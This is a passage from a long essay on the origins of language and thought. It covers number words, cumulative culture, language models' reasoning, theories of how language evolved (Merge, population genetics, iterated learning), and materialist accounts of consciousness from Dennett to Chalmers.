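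The difference might have come from their way of life, since people who never count money have less practice with exact numbers. But in 2012 Frank and another team found that English speakers made the same kind of mistakes on similar tasks while repeating speech. In Nicaragua, Elizabet Spaepen and colleagues (2011) studied a few deaf adults who had jobs and handled money but had never learned a language. They too had trouble exactly matching groups of more than three.

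Frank and his colleagues describe number words as a technology, which seems right. A person who says "seven" to herself can remember the number when she walks into the next room. Written digits serve the same purpose, and the men with aphasia used them when they had trouble with number words. People need learned symbols to work with large exact numbers, but a counting list is only a small part of a language and requires no grammar.

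### What a society knows

In 1861 three explorers, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King, ran short of food at Cooper Creek in the Australian desert. The Yandruwandha, who lived there, gave them cakes made from nardoo, a fern. The explorers learned to gather and grind it themselves and ate large amounts, but they grew steadily weaker. Burke and Wills died. King went to live with the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a rescue party arrived.

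Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Many historians think the explorers left out some of the steps that make it safe, such as roasting it or mixing it with plenty of water, though scurvy and hunger may also have contributed. The Yandruwandha could prepare it safely without knowing about vitamins because their ancestors had found a method that worked, perhaps through many small improvements, and each generation had taught it to the next. Researchers call this process cumulative culture. It lets people of ordinary ability use solutions that none of them could have found alone.

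People can pass on some skills by showing and copying, without talking. In 2015 Thomas Morgan and colleagues had volunteers learn to strike sharp flakes from stone and then teach the next person in a chain. Those who could only watch did little better than those who had only finished flakes to study. People learned more when their teachers could gesture or talk. Language is probably even more useful for knowledge that nobody can demonstrate on the spot, such as where to find water in a drought that comes once in thirty years.

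Language is itself a product of this process. Senghas (2003) found that each group of Nicaraguan children changed the sign language they had learned from older children, and that the next group started from the improved version, so no single child had to invent the whole language.

Dennett wrote that language in effect joins human brains together, so that each person benefits from the thinking of millions of others. Fedorenko and colleagues similarly doubt that humans could have been so successful without the culture that language made possible. They disagree with Dennett mainly about how far language also changes the way each person thinks.

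### Language models enter the dispute

Large language models made the question practical, because they seemed to have acquired language first. In 2024, Kyle Mahowald and colleagues, again including Fedorenko, distinguished formal competence, the command of a language's rules and patterns, from functional competence, the ability to use it in the world. Functional competence includes reasoning, knowing facts and keeping track of a situation. The researchers judged that the models of the time had almost mastered formal competence but were unreliable at functional competence. They expected that models would need special training or extra components to reason well.

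This distinction fits what researchers know about people. Some people with Williams syndrome, a genetic condition, have an intellectual disability but speak almost typically. Fluent text is therefore weak evidence of good reasoning. But the 2024 verdict is now out of date, because developers have since trained models extensively on problems whose answers a computer can check, and the models have become far better at mathematics and programming.

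In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, whom *Futurism* describes as the founder of Cognitive Resonance, drew a stronger conclusion from the same neuroscience. In an essay for The Verge, quoted in Slashdot's *'AI Can't Think'*, he wrote that "human thinking is largely independent of human language" and that there was therefore little reason to expect better models of language to match human intelligence. He argued that a person who loses language can still think, but that nothing is left of a language model without it.

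Riley's first claim is broadly correct for adults, but his conclusion does not follow. *The Larger Language Mistake*, a blog post replying to him, points out that thought and language can use separate parts of the brain even though sentences carry a great deal of information about thoughts. Writing down a chess player's moves is separate from choosing them, but someone who studied enough written games could learn to play. In 2022, Kenneth Li and colleagues tested something similar by training a small language model on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. The model developed an internal record of which squares were occupied and by whom, and when the researchers altered that record, its choice of moves changed to match.

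The blog post's own experiment is less convincing. Claude was given a well-known joke paper in which every word is "chicken" and worked out from the numbers and diagrams that the original subject was probably image or video compression. But the paper has been online for years, so Claude may have learned about it in training.

Riley also argued that much human knowledge, such as how to ride a bicycle, never gets put into words. According to *The Larger Language Mistake*, he later said his main point was only that more text would not be enough to produce all-knowing robots. That claim is much easier to defend, and it is compatible with machines that learn from images, from robots' movements or by trial and error, as many now do.

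Language models may depend on language more than people do. Even Claude's silent reasoning relied heavily on patterns linked to particular words, whereas the language areas of the human brain are mostly inactive during reasoning. Riley was right that models and people work differently, but a machine might still reason well in a way that people do not.

### Which version of step 1 survives?

Adults do not need language for thinking in general, so step 1 is false if it means that they do. Language does seem necessary for developing some abilities fully, especially understanding false beliefs, and people need symbols of some kind to handle large exact numbers. The best-supported claim is that societies need language to build up most of what people know. A theory of how an adult brain solves problems can therefore treat language as one of its tools and explain a great deal without explaining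 the origin of language.

Societies depend on language, but whether intelligence does too depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Burke and Wills could presumably learn as quickly as the Yandruwandha who fed them at Cooper Creek, so they were no less intelligent by Chollet's standard, which discounts what someone already knows. But if intelligence is the ability to solve problems and reach goals, inherited knowledge is a large part of it, and the Yandruwandha had more of the ability needed there. Under that definition, a theory of how humans became so much more capable than other apes has to explain how they came to have language.

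## How far has science explained the origin of language?

Researchers have proposed many explanations of how human language began. They disagree about when it arose, whether it came suddenly or slowly, and whether people first used it for talking or for thinking.

A complete explanation would have to cover at least five things. People use symbols, learned sounds or gestures that can stand for absent things, as the word "leopard" does when no leopard is nearby. They combine symbols by rules. They learn to produce the sounds or signs of the people around them, while chimpanzees hardly learn their calls this way. They want to tell each other things, even when only the listener benefits. Finally, the explanation must include when language began, because the date determines how much time evolution had and which extinct relatives might have talked.

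The linguist Derek Bickerton thought syntax was the basis of human thought. According to *How Language and Human Altruism Evolved Hand in Hand* (2022), he wanted any theory of the origin of language to explain why people cooperate so readily with non-relatives, and why the pressures that produced language acted on only one line of apes.

### Why there is so little direct evidence

Speech leaves no fossils, and the nearest thing is the hyoid, a small throat bone that supports the tongue. A hyoid found at Kebara in Israel looks very like a modern one, though it belonged to a Neanderthal, a member of an extinct human group closely related to our own. Bolhuis, Tattersall and colleagues (2014), in *How Could Language Have Evolved?*, point out that nobody is sure where in the neck it sat, and that a throat able to make speech sounds does not prove that anyone spoke. The ability to hear differences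 between speech sounds does not prove it either, since chinchillas can tell a "b" from a "p". Nor does brain size show whether a species had language, because Neanderthal brains were on average larger than ours.

Biologists usually reconstruct the history of a trait by comparing species that have it. Humans are the only living species with language, so biologists can compare only some of its parts. For example, young songbirds learn their songs from adults and go through a stage like babbling, but they don't rearrange the notes to say something new.

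Archaeologists therefore look for objects that seem to have had a meaning. The earliest that Bolhuis and colleagues accept are pierced shell beads about 100,000 years old and engraved pieces about 80,000 years old from Blombos Cave in South Africa. But people could have been talking for 100,000 years before that without leaving any evidence for archaeologists to find.

### Merge

In *Why Only Us*, Berwick and Chomsky (2016) try to narrow the problem by separating the core of language from the means of expressing it. Speech and hearing have long histories in other animals, and so do some of the abilities involved in thinking. They argue that the new element was an operation called Merge, which takes two items, X and Y, and forms the set {X, Y}. Each item can be a word or the result of an earlier Merge.

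The sentence "Boys ate the apples" takes three steps:

1. Merge "the" and "apples" to get {the, apples}.
2. Merge "ate" with the result to get {ate, {the, apples}}.
3. Merge "boys" with that to get {boys, {ate, {the, apples}}}.

The sets that Merge forms have no order, so the speaker's language determines which word comes first. Japanese speakers, for example, put the verb at the end. Because Merge can apply to its own output, any sentence can be made longer. A speaker can extend "boys ate the apples" to "Ana knows boys ate the apples".

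Merge can also join a set to something already inside it. For example, joining {boys, {ate, what}} to the "what" inside it forms {what, {boys, {ate, what}}}. English speakers pronounce only the first "what", as in "Guess what boys ate", but they understand it in both places, as a question word and as the thing eaten.

People seem to interpret sentences by this kind of structure rather than by word order. In "Birds that fly instinctively swim", "instinctively" can describe either the flying or the swimming. In "Instinctively, birds that fly swim", it can describe only the swimming, even though "fly" is the nearer word. In the nested structure, "swim" is closer because "fly" is one level further down, inside the phrase "birds that fly".

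This is good evidence that grammar has levels, but it does not explain where words came from. Bolhuis and colleagues, who include Berwick and Chomsky, say that language also needed word-like concepts to combine, and that any suggestion that these came before Merge is speculation. So even if they are right about Merge, symbols, the first item on the list, still need an explanation.

### The case for one recent change

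Berwick and Chomsky think Merge came from a small genetic change that rewired one individual's brain and was inherited by that individual's descendants. In their account, Merge first helped them think and plan, and people began to use it for communication only later. This would explain how Merge could be useful to the first person who had it, even though she had no one else with grammar to talk to. But the explanation relies on the view that language is mainly for thought, and the studies of aphasia count against that view.

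Berwick and Chomsky argue that language has a recent origin. A baby from anywhere in the world can learn any language, so the capacity was presumably in place before modern humans spread out of Africa about 60,000 years ago. Modern human anatomy appeared about 200,000 years ago, and the first clearly symbolic objects came much later. Before that, stone tools sometimes hardly changed for a million years. Only 87 genes make proteins that differ between all living people and Neanderthals. Berwick and Chomsky conclude that there was little time for anything complicated to evolve. In the talk *Songs to Syntax*, Berwick called a sudden origin through a minor mutation the simplest assumption.

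The argument about time is weaker than it sounds. The period from 200,000 to 60,000 years ago spans more than 5,000 generations. Berwick and Chomsky themselves give examples of people adapting within a few thousand years, such as Tibetans who adapted to thin air and dairy farmers who adapted to drinking milk as adults. If one useful change can spread that fast, several could have spread in 140,000 years, especially if they spread at the same time.

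They also argue that Merge has to be all or nothing, because half of an operation that joins two things would join nothing. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, reply that a simple operation may need a complicated biological basis. They suggest that the ability to join separate items came before the ability to reuse an item from inside a set. Berwick and Chomsky (2019), in *All or nothing*, respond that each of these abilities is more complicated than Merge, since each is Merge with an extra restriction. They add that even simple questions such as "Where are you going?" use both. But they agree that many evolutionary steps came before Merge, and that in general the number of such steps can't be inferred from how simple an operation is.

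Martins and Boeckx have the stronger argument on the point that matters for genetics. Even if Merge is either present or absent, it could have required many changes and appeared in one generation with the last of them. The ability to use it could also have grown gradually. An ancestor who could keep track of two levels of structure would have been able to say less than one who could keep track of four, even if both had Merge.

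### The odds for a new mutation

Most new mutations disappear, including most helpful ones. The first carrier may die young, have no children, or have only children who don't inherit the mutation. Berwick and Chomsky cite an Icelandic study of women with a rearranged stretch of chromosome 17. On average they had about 10 per cent more children than other women, but 764 of them had none.

There is a standard way to estimate the odds. Suppose each carrier leaves an average of 1 + s carriers in the next generation, where s is the advantage. Let p be the probability that the descendants of the first carrier never die out. If the number of children varies at random in the usual way (a Poisson distribution) and the population is large,

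1 − p = e^(−(1 + s)p).

The left side is the chance that the line dies out, and the right side is the chance that every child's line dies out. When s and p are small, the right side is roughly 1 − (1 + s)p + p²/2. Cancelling the terms the two sides share leaves sp = p²/2, so p is about 2s.

A mutation that gives its carriers 1 per cent more children (s = 0.01) therefore has about a 2 per cent chance of spreading, compared with one in 20,000 for a mutation with no effect in a population of 10,000 people. For an advantage of 10 per cent, Discover's *Out of the boundary* gives the chance as 20 per cent. This is slightly too high because the shortcut works best for small advantages, and the full equation gives 18 per cent. Berwick and Chomsky quote an estimate that of 700 beneficial mutations with s = 0.01 in human ancestors, 14 would have spread to everyone, which is also 2 per cent.

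So if Merge came from one mutation that happened once, it needed either a large advantage or a lot of luck.

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions for the sake of argument and asked how probable such a mutation was. They treated two questions separately: how often a mutation of a given size arises, and how likely it is to spread once it has. Theory suggests that among beneficial mutations the large ones are much rarer, in a pattern called an exponential distribution. De Boer and colleagues estimated the average size from experiments on a virus, which suggested an advantage between 1/53 and 1/37. They used 1/30, to avoid being unfair to large mutations. The share of beneficial mutations with an advantage of at least s is then e^(−30s). The last column below comes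 from the equation for p.

| Advantage (s) | Beneficial mutations at least this large | Chance of spreading |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 74% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 5% | 18% |
| 0.2 | 0.25% | 31% |
| 1 | about 1 in 10 trillion | 80% |

A mutation that doubled the number of children its carriers had would very probably spread, but such a mutation would hardly ever arise. De Boer and colleagues then simulated evolution by adding up successful mutations until their total advantage reached 1. A single mutation almost never reached that total. Nearly every run included at least one mutation with a fairly large advantage, between 0.1 and 0.4, along with smaller ones. They concluded that a moderate number of medium-sized steps was the most likely route.

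The figures are rough, since nobody knows how well a virus represents humans. The total of 1 is also an assumption. Berwick and Chomsky describe an advantage of 0.1 as extremely high. If Merge gave its first carriers no more than that, the table gives no strong reason to rule out a single mutation, because one beneficial mutation in twenty is that large. So de Boer and colleagues have shown that population genetics gives no reason to prefer one step, contrary to Berwick and Chomsky's claim, but they have not shown that Merge arose in several steps.

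### Gradual accounts

Steven Pinker and Paul Bloom made the best-known case for gradual evolution in *Natural Language and Natural Selection* (1990). They compared language to the eye. Both have many parts that work together to do something useful, and natural selection is the only known natural process that produces such things. In their view, language evolved because it let people turn a thought into a string of sounds that others could turn back into the thought.

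They also answered the objection that half a grammar would be useless. Toddlers, tourists and writers of newspaper headlines use less than full grammar, and people usually understand them. An ancestor whose grammar was slightly better than her family's could make herself understood, because her relatives could guess her meaning, and some of them would have inherited the same improvement. Lieberman (2015), in *Language Did Not Spring Forth 100,000 Years Ago*, likewise argues that language evolved over millions of years and mainly for communication.

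Pinker and Bloom achieved their main aim, which was to show that language could have evolved gradually. They gave less reason to think that it did. Sharing information would presumably be useful to chimpanzees too, but they do little of it, and the psychologist Michael Tomasello tried to explain why. In one type of experiment, someone hides food in one of two containers and points to the right one. Chimpanzees usually choose no better than chance. But if a person reaches for the container as though she wants the food herself, they choose correctly. They can work out what a competitor is after, but don't seem to expect anyone to help them. By about their first birthday, before they can say much, children point out things that an adult is looking for.

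Tomasello concluded that our ancestors first evolved the ability to share goals and attention, probably because they had to find food together, and that gestures and then speech grew out of this cooperation. His theory addresses the motive for language better than it addresses grammar. Dogs are also good at following a pointing finger but have not developed language, so this ability alone cannot be enough.

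*How (and why) languages became more complex as we evolved more prosocial* (2025) links language to a similar change in temperament. On this view, humans became less aggressive, much as domestic animals did. Friendlier people would have interacted more, giving them more opportunity to develop complex languages.

In *The Symbolic Species* (1997), the anthropologist Terrence Deacon argued that learning a symbol is harder than learning that a bell means dinner, because a symbol gets its meaning partly from its relations to other symbols. He discussed two chimpanzees, Sherman and Austin, who learned to ask for food by pressing keys with signs on them. They needed long training to learn which signs went together, such as "pour" with drinks and "give" with solid food. But once they had learned the system, they could add signs for new foods almost at once.

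Deacon thought that early humans first needed symbols for social agreements such as marriage, because a promise can't be pointed at. In his view, brains and languages then shaped each other, with selection favouring people who found symbols easier to learn. The idea about marriage is speculative. The chimpanzee example is more useful because it suggests that apes can learn a few symbols, though only with a great deal of help, so evolution may not have had to start from nothing.

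Some linguists who accept Merge have looked for its evolutionary precursors. *Human language evolution* (2021) derives Merge from planning actions, such as making a tool and then using it to do something else. Bolhuis and colleagues reject this kind of explanation and argue that a series of movements is more like the letters of the alphabet, which come in a fixed order, than like a sentence.

These theories conflict less than their proponents sometimes suggest. Tomasello mostly explains why people wanted to communicate, Deacon how they came to have symbols, and the linguists how they came to combine those symbols, so all three could be partly right.

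### Languages that change as people learn them

In 2008 Simon Kirby, Hannah Cornish and Kenny Smith tested whether a language could acquire structure without anyone designing it. They made up an "alien language" of 27 words, each naming a different picture. Each picture showed a square, circle or triangle in one of three colours, moving in one of three ways. The words were random strings of syllables, so the names for a black square and a black circle had nothing in common.

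The first participant studied about half the words and then had to name all 27 pictures, including those she had never seen. Her answers, mistakes included, became the language that the next participant studied, and so on through ten people. None of them knew their answers would go to anyone else. The researchers ran four of these chains.

The languages became much easier to learn because they lost words. In one chain only five words were left, and one of them covered everything that moved sideways. In four more chains, if someone used one word for several pictures, the researchers showed the next person that word with only one of them, without telling the participants. This time the words developed parts. In one chain, words for black things began with "n", words for blue things with "l" and words for red things with "r", while endings such as "ki" and "plo" showed how the thing moved. A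 person could now name a picture she had never seen by putting the parts together.

*How Culture and Biology Interact to Shape Language and the Language Faculty* (2018) explains this kind of change by two pressures on real languages. Words and rules tend to disappear if they are hard to learn or if they don't help people to communicate. The first set of chains had only the pressure to be easy to learn, and the result was a language in which people could say very little. Removing duplicates simulated the pressure to be useful for communication.

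One objection is that the participants already spoke a language whose words have parts, and may have carried this structure over into the experiment. Cornish, Dale and colleagues (2017), in *Sequence Memory Constraints Give Rise to Language-Like Structure through Iterated Learning*, used a task without meanings. In the design, as described in *The language faculty that wasn't* (2015), each person tried to remember 15 strings of consonants, and the strings they recalled went to the next person in a chain of ten. The strings gradually came to share reusable chunks, as words and phrases do. These participants also had language, but Nicolas Claidière and colleagues (2014) found a similar effect in baboons, who had to remember which squares on a grid had lit up. As the patterns passed from one baboon to the next, they became more regular and easier to reproduce.

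The Nicaraguan children who built a sign language had no earlier language to copy, and each new group made it more systematic. Together with the experiments, this suggests that some of the structure of language could have come from repeated learning, without a separate genetic change for each rule. *The interaction engine* (2022) goes further and attributes most of the complexity of languages to cultural evolution, because languages differ at every level from sounds to syntax. But baboons can pass on patterns indefinitely without starting to talk, so scientists still have to explain what human learners brought to the process.

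### When did it happen?

Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025), in *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, used genetics to find the latest date by which people must have had the capacity for language. The first lasting division among the ancestors of living people probably separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else's. Geneticists can estimate the date of this split from the genetic differences that have built up since. Miyagawa and colleagues combined 15 studies and put it at about 135,000 years ago, plus or minus 20,000. The descendants of both groups have languages of the same general kind, so they probably inherited the capacity from ancestors who lived before the split.

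If two populations that separated both have the capacity for language, it most likely arose before they split. The genetic argument does not show how long before, and the populations may have gone on having children together after the split, which could have spread a later mutation to both. The limits given by individual studies also range from 53,000 to 210,000 years.

Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language then led to the wider use of beads, pigments and engravings from about 100,000 years ago. It may have, but they need to explain the gap of some 35,000 years between the two. Population growth or contact between groups could also have made such objects more common.

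Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, put the origin much earlier. They argue that the common ancestor of modern humans and Neanderthals already had something like modern language about half a million years ago. If they are right, language had far more time to evolve, and the main argument for a sudden change fails. Berwick and Chomsky regard the evidence that Neanderthals used symbols as exceptionally thin. Miyagawa and colleagues accept that Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and decorated their bodies, but not that they did so routinely.

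### Bonobos, mice and a London family

In 2025 Mélissa Berthet, Martin Surbeck and Simon Townsend reported that wild bonobos combine calls in meaningful ways. They recorded 700 calls and call combinations and noted more than 300 details about the circumstances of each, such as whether the caller was feeding or travelling. They treated calls made in similar circumstances as similar in meaning, then checked whether the meaning of each combination was related to the meanings of its parts. They found such a relationship in four combinations. In three of these, one call seemed to modify the other instead of just adding to it. Similarly, "terrible chef" means someone who is bad at being a chef, while "French chef" just means someone who is French and a chef.

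The researchers had to infer the calls' meanings from the circumstances, and bonobos may understand them differently. They also did not show that bonobos put one combination inside another, which makes Merge so powerful. But the result makes it harder to claim that meaningful combination began with humans.

Geneticists have had less success finding a change that explains language. In 2001 they traced a severe speech disorder in a London family to a damaged gene called FOXP2. A year later, another team concluded that the human version of the gene had spread rapidly within the last 200,000 years, which seemed to fit a sudden origin of language. Researchers then found that Neanderthals had the same version. In 2018 Elizabeth Atkinson and colleagues examined a larger and more varied group of people and found no sign of recent selection on the gene. The earlier result probably arose because the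 sample included too few Africans. FOXP2 still matters for speech, but many other animals have a version of it, and Berwick and Chomsky compare it to a printer attached to a computer, meaning that it helps people express language rather than form it.

Nearly everyone alive has a version of NOVA1, another gene active in the brain, that differs from the Neanderthal version by one amino acid in its protein. In 2025 Yoko Tajima, Robert Darnell and colleagues gave mice the human version, which changed the calls of pups separated from their mothers and of courting adult males. But mice are born with most of their calls, while people have to learn to speak, and nobody knows what the same genetic change did in people.

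This kind of evidence fits a long history better than a single event. Inbal Arnon and colleagues (2025) proposed a framework in *Science* in which language depends on several abilities with separate histories, including learning to produce sounds, finding structure in what others say, and wanting to share information. Biology made these abilities possible, and languages then developed from them through culture. De Boer and colleagues had also favoured an explanation in which genes and culture evolved together. This is probably the most promising approach, although it is more a plan for research than an account of what happened. It does make the work easier to divide, since a biologist can study vocal learning in birds before anyone has explained grammar.

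### The sceptics

Hauser, Yang and colleagues (2014), in *The mystery of language evolution*, argued that research had explained almost nothing about how and why the capacity for language evolved. As *Mother Schema, Obstetric Dilemma, and the Origin of Behavioral Modernity* summarises their case, they found nothing in animals relevantly like language. Fossils and artefacts did not show how early humans thought, and the genetic evidence was too poor to connect genes with grammar. Mathematical models rested on unfounded, untested assumptions.

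Chomsky, Berwick and the anthropologist Ian Tattersall wrote the sceptical review with five others. Three months later they also co-wrote the essay by Bolhuis and colleagues, which proposed that Merge arose in a single, rapid event. The essay describes this proposal as far from established, so it is compatible with the review. But if the review's arguments are convincing, they apply to the single-mutation theory as well.

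*The Evolution of Musicality* (2018) defends research on language evolution against these criticisms. It calls Chomsky's position "mysterianism", the view that some questions may be beyond human understanding, and replies that research methods have clearly improved. That is a fair reply to part of the review. The complaint that nobody tested models was too broad even in 2014, because Kirby and others had been testing theirs on people for years. Kirby says in *Culture and biology in the origins of linguistic structure* (2017) that they began the experiments to find out whether real learners behave like simulated ones. The bonobo study has since weakened the claim about animals.

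The complaint about genes has held up best. The mouse study links a gene to calls, not to grammar. The complaint about fossils is also still largely correct, and new methods may not help much, because some of the evidence probably never existed in a lasting form. The geneticist Richard Lewontin, who co-wrote the paper, had argued in 1998 that people might never learn how human thinking evolved.

### An unknown history and an impossible one

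Scientists know of many possible histories of how language began, but have too little evidence to choose between them. They can observe selection, learning and cooperation today, so they are not without any explanation of how it could have happened. Archaeologists similarly still argue about whether the first people in the Americas came down the coast by boat or walked inland between the ice sheets, but none of them concludes that people could not have got there.

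The weaker form of step 4 is that materialist science has not supplied a theory of how language arose. This requires only that there is no agreed account, and it is correct if "theory" means an account that covers all five items on the list and has evidence favoring it over its rivals. The stronger form, that materialist science cannot supply such a theory, requires a reason to think that no physical process could have produced language. None of the evidence here provides one. Even Hauser and colleagues argued from missing evidence, and they ended by suggesting ways to look for more.

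If the evidence has been lost for good, science might never be able to explain exactly how language began. That limit would have nothing to do with materialism, because people who believe that language came from outside nature also lack any record of speech from 135,000 years ago.

Scientists' knowledge of the brain has a more serious gap. Berwick and Chomsky admit that nobody understands how nerve cells carry out Merge, or even how the brain stores and retrieves information in the way Merge seems to require. Until somebody does, biologists can't say exactly what had to evolve. But researchers don't need fossils to work on this part of the problem, because they can study it in living people.

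## Can a materialist theory explain consciousness, language and intelligence together?

Some materialists have tried to explain intelligence, consciousness and the origin of language in a single theory. If one of them succeeded, step 4 would be false, because materialist science would have the theories that step 3 requires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, the entrepreneur Max Bennett and the AI researcher Blaise Agüera y Arcas have made three of the most ambitious attempts.

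### Dennett: talking to oneself

In his lecture *The Magic of Consciousness*, Dennett says that a human body has about a hundred trillion cells and that none of them is conscious. The same thought about molecules troubled Wallace, who concluded that matter alone could not think. Dennett concludes instead that consciousness is something the cells do together, and that people partly learn how to do it.

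In *Consciousness Explained* (1991), Daniel Dennett imagined how people might have started talking to themselves. Early humans who were stuck on a problem asked each other for help. One day somebody asked when nobody else was there, heard her own question, and found herself answering it. One part of her brain had information that another part needed, but nothing connected the two directly, so the question had to go out through her mouth and back in through her ears. People with this habit could later ask themselves questions under their breath, and then silently.

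Dennett thought that language and culture install a kind of program in the brain, much as a chess program turns a general-purpose computer into a chess machine while it runs. The brain does many things at once, and inner speech makes it take them one at a time, so that a person can plan, criticise her plan and try again. In a passage reproduced in the University at Buffalo's *Dennett (1992) quotes* (2009), he called human consciousness "a huge complex of memes", which are pieces of culture, such as words, tunes and techniques, that people copy from each other. On this account, language made people both more intelligent and conscious in the human way, without a new organ in the brain.

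Dennett proposed a test of what animals can do without words. A chimpanzee watches once while somebody opens a door by stamping three times, turning in a circle and pressing two buttons together. If people need words to store and replay such a sequence at short notice, the chimpanzee should do badly.

Dennett's theory also suggests that people who rarely talk to themselves should think differently. In 2024 Johanne Nedergaard and Gary Lupyan found that people who reported little inner speech were worse at remembering words and judging rhymes than people who reported a lot, but about as good at switching between tasks. Dennett could reply that the brains of people with little inner speech had acquired the same habits in a silent form, which may be true but makes the theory harder to test.

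The account explains little about where grammar came from, since words can spread only among brains already able to copy them. It also seems to leave feeling unexplained. Inner speech might explain how a person comes to have a running commentary on her life, but babies and dogs have no such commentary and still seem to feel pain. Dennett answered that pain has no further ingredient for a theory to explain, but that view needs its own defence.

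### Bennett: five breakthroughs

In *A Brief History of Intelligence* (2023), Max Bennett tells the story as five steps, each building on the ones before.

| Breakthrough | Where it appeared | What it made possible |
|---|---|---|
| Steering | The first animals with a left and a right side | Turning towards good things and away from bad ones |
| Reinforcing | Early vertebrates | Learning by trial and error |
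| Simulating | Early mammals | Imagining an action before trying it |
| Mentalising | Early primates | Understanding one's own mind and the minds of others |
| Speaking | Early humans | Passing on what one has imagined or learned |

The second step has the best evidence. Learning by trial and error is difficult when results come late. For example, a chess player who loses on move 40 cannot tell which move was the mistake. In the 1980s the computer scientist Richard Sutton developed a method in which a program keeps predicting how well things will go and learns whenever its prediction changes. In the 1990s Wolfram Schultz and colleagues found the same pattern in monkeys. Cells that release dopamine fired when a monkey received unexpected juice. Once the monkey had learned that a light came before the juice, the cells fired at the light instead. If the juice did not follow, their firing dropped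 at the moment it was due.

If Bennett's order is right, no animal in our line of descent had a later ability before the earlier ones. Comparisons with living animals are less clear. Jumping spiders of the genus *Portia* can look over a route to their prey and then follow it even when they lose sight of the prey. This looks like simulating, though spiders are not mammals. Bennett can say that spiders evolved planning separately, but then his theory is a history of one branch of animals, and another branch could have reached intelligence in a different order.

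Bennett explains language partly by instincts that babies show before they can speak. They take turns making sounds with adults and look where adults are looking, and he thinks these instincts let a large but otherwise ordinary primate brain learn to talk. Like Tomasello's theory, this explains the motive for language better than it explains grammar. The five steps are also all things that animals do, so Bennett can explain why it is useful for a rat to imagine the left-hand path, but not why imagining it should feel like anything to the rat.

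### Agüera y Arcas: prediction all the way up

Blaise Agüera y Arcas (2025), a vice president at Google, starts further back, with life. In an essay about his book *What Is Intelligence?*, he describes how the mathematician John von Neumann worked out in the 1940s that a thing needs two parts to build a copy of itself, a set of instructions and a builder that follows them, and that the instructions must include how to make the builder. Biologists later found both parts in living cells, where DNA carries the instructions and structures called ribosomes do the building. Agüera y Arcas concludes that life is a form of computation.

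He and his colleagues supported this with an experiment in 2024. They filled a computer with short strings of random symbols. Then they joined two strings chosen at random, ran the result as a program that could rewrite itself, and separated the two halves again, repeating these steps millions of times. Although nothing in the set-up rewarded copying, programs that copied themselves appeared and took over in many runs.

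Agüera y Arcas argues that living things survive by predicting whatever matters to them. A bacterium that swims towards sugar is acting on a very simple prediction, and he is willing to call this a basic form of consciousness. Other minds are the hardest things to predict because they are making predictions too. When two people meet in a narrow corridor, each has to guess which way the other will step, while the other makes the same kind of guess about them. An animal that gets good at predicting others has to model how they see it, and so acquires a model of itself, which he calls self-consciousness.

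If Agüera y Arcas is right, brains should have grown most in animals with complicated social lives, and he says they did in primates, whales, bats and birds. But in 2017 Alex DeCasien and colleagues compared more than 140 primate species and found that diet predicted brain size better than social group size did. Octopuses are also a problem for his theory, because they are clever even though most live alone. He cites only unpublished work for his claim that mutual modelling greatly increases cooperation.

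Agüera y Arcas compares conscious experience to recognising fruit. Someone who walks through a forest and picks only the fruit must be able to recognise it, and nobody imagines a "fruit zombie" that picks fruit without recognising it. He thinks consciousness is similarly just the ability to deal with other minds while taking into account how they see one's own mind. By this standard, he judges current AI models to be conscious, since a helpful assistant has to model its user.

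The comparison works for recognition because recognising fruit means little more than being able to pick it out. Experience is different, since a machine in a packing plant can separate ripe tomatoes from green ones, and few people suppose that it sees red. Agüera y Arcas gives a reasonable account of why social animals came to model themselves, but he then calls that ability "consciousness" and treats the question of experience as answered. He also writes little about how language began.

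### Zombies

Each of these accounts explains what a brain does, and Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that no such account can be enough to explain consciousness. He used the idea of a philosophical zombie, an exact physical copy of a person that behaves exactly as the person does but has no experience. If it touches a hot stove, it pulls its hand away and shouts that it hurts without feeling any pain.

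The argument runs as follows.

(1) It is conceivable that there could be a world physically identical to ours in which everyone is a zombie.

(2) If a world is conceivable, and careful thought reveals no contradiction in it, that world is possible.

(3) If the zombie world is possible, physical facts do not determine the facts about experience, because that world has the same physical facts as ours but no experience.

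(4) Materialism says that physical facts fix everything.

(5) So materialism is false.

Chalmers's argument requires only that zombies could have existed, and he does not think that they do. The hard problem supports (1). Nobody who knows how water molecules move can coherently imagine them moving that way without the water being liquid, but someone with a complete description of a brain in pain seems able to imagine that nothing hurts. Chalmers explains this difference by arguing that physics describes only structure and change, from which a scientist can derive only more structure and change.

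Many materialists reject (2) because people can imagine water without hydrogen and find no contradiction, even though such water is impossible. Chalmers replies that these people are really imagining something else that looks and tastes like water, which is possible. That explanation does not work for pain, because a feeling that seems exactly like pain is pain.

### A gap in our concepts

The most common materialist answer is that people have two ways of thinking about the same brain state. A lost hiker with a perfect map learns something when she finds out where she is, even though the map already showed that place. Similarly, a scientist who had read everything about colour vision but had never seen red would learn something when she first saw a tomato. On this view, she gains a new way of thinking about a brain state she already knew about. Materialists who take this view say that zombies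 are conceivable because the two ways of thinking are so different, and that the gap is in human concepts rather than in nature.

Materialists say that people have a special set of concepts for their own experiences. Chalmers replies with a dilemma about whether a zombie, which has no experiences, would have these concepts. If it would, having the concepts cannot explain how people know about their experiences. If it would not, the concepts depend on something that the physical facts leave out.

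Materialists can accept the first half and say that a person and her physical copy have the same concepts because the copy would be conscious too. They hold that pain is the same thing as a certain brain state, so a copy without pain is as impossible as a party that Mark Twain attended without Samuel Clemens. Since Twain was Clemens, nobody needs to explain why they always appeared together. This position is consistent, and Chalmers has not refuted it. But historians can show that Twain was Clemens by following one man through his life. Materialists accept that pain is a brain state because the two occur together and one thing is simpler than two, and they have not explained how the brain state comes to hurt.

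### Illusionism

Dennett was more radical and denied that qualia exist. Qualia are the private, indescribable qualities that experiences are supposed to have, such as the redness of red. Dennett said that people only seem to have them. Keith Frankish later named this view illusionism.

Dennett asked how a person can tell whether the red of Santa's suit is darker than the red in the American flag. A computer with a camera could compare them without any inner patches of colour, by giving each shade a number and subtracting one from the other. Dennett thought that the brain does something similar. People do not know how their brains compare colours, so they imagine that they are looking at two inner patches.

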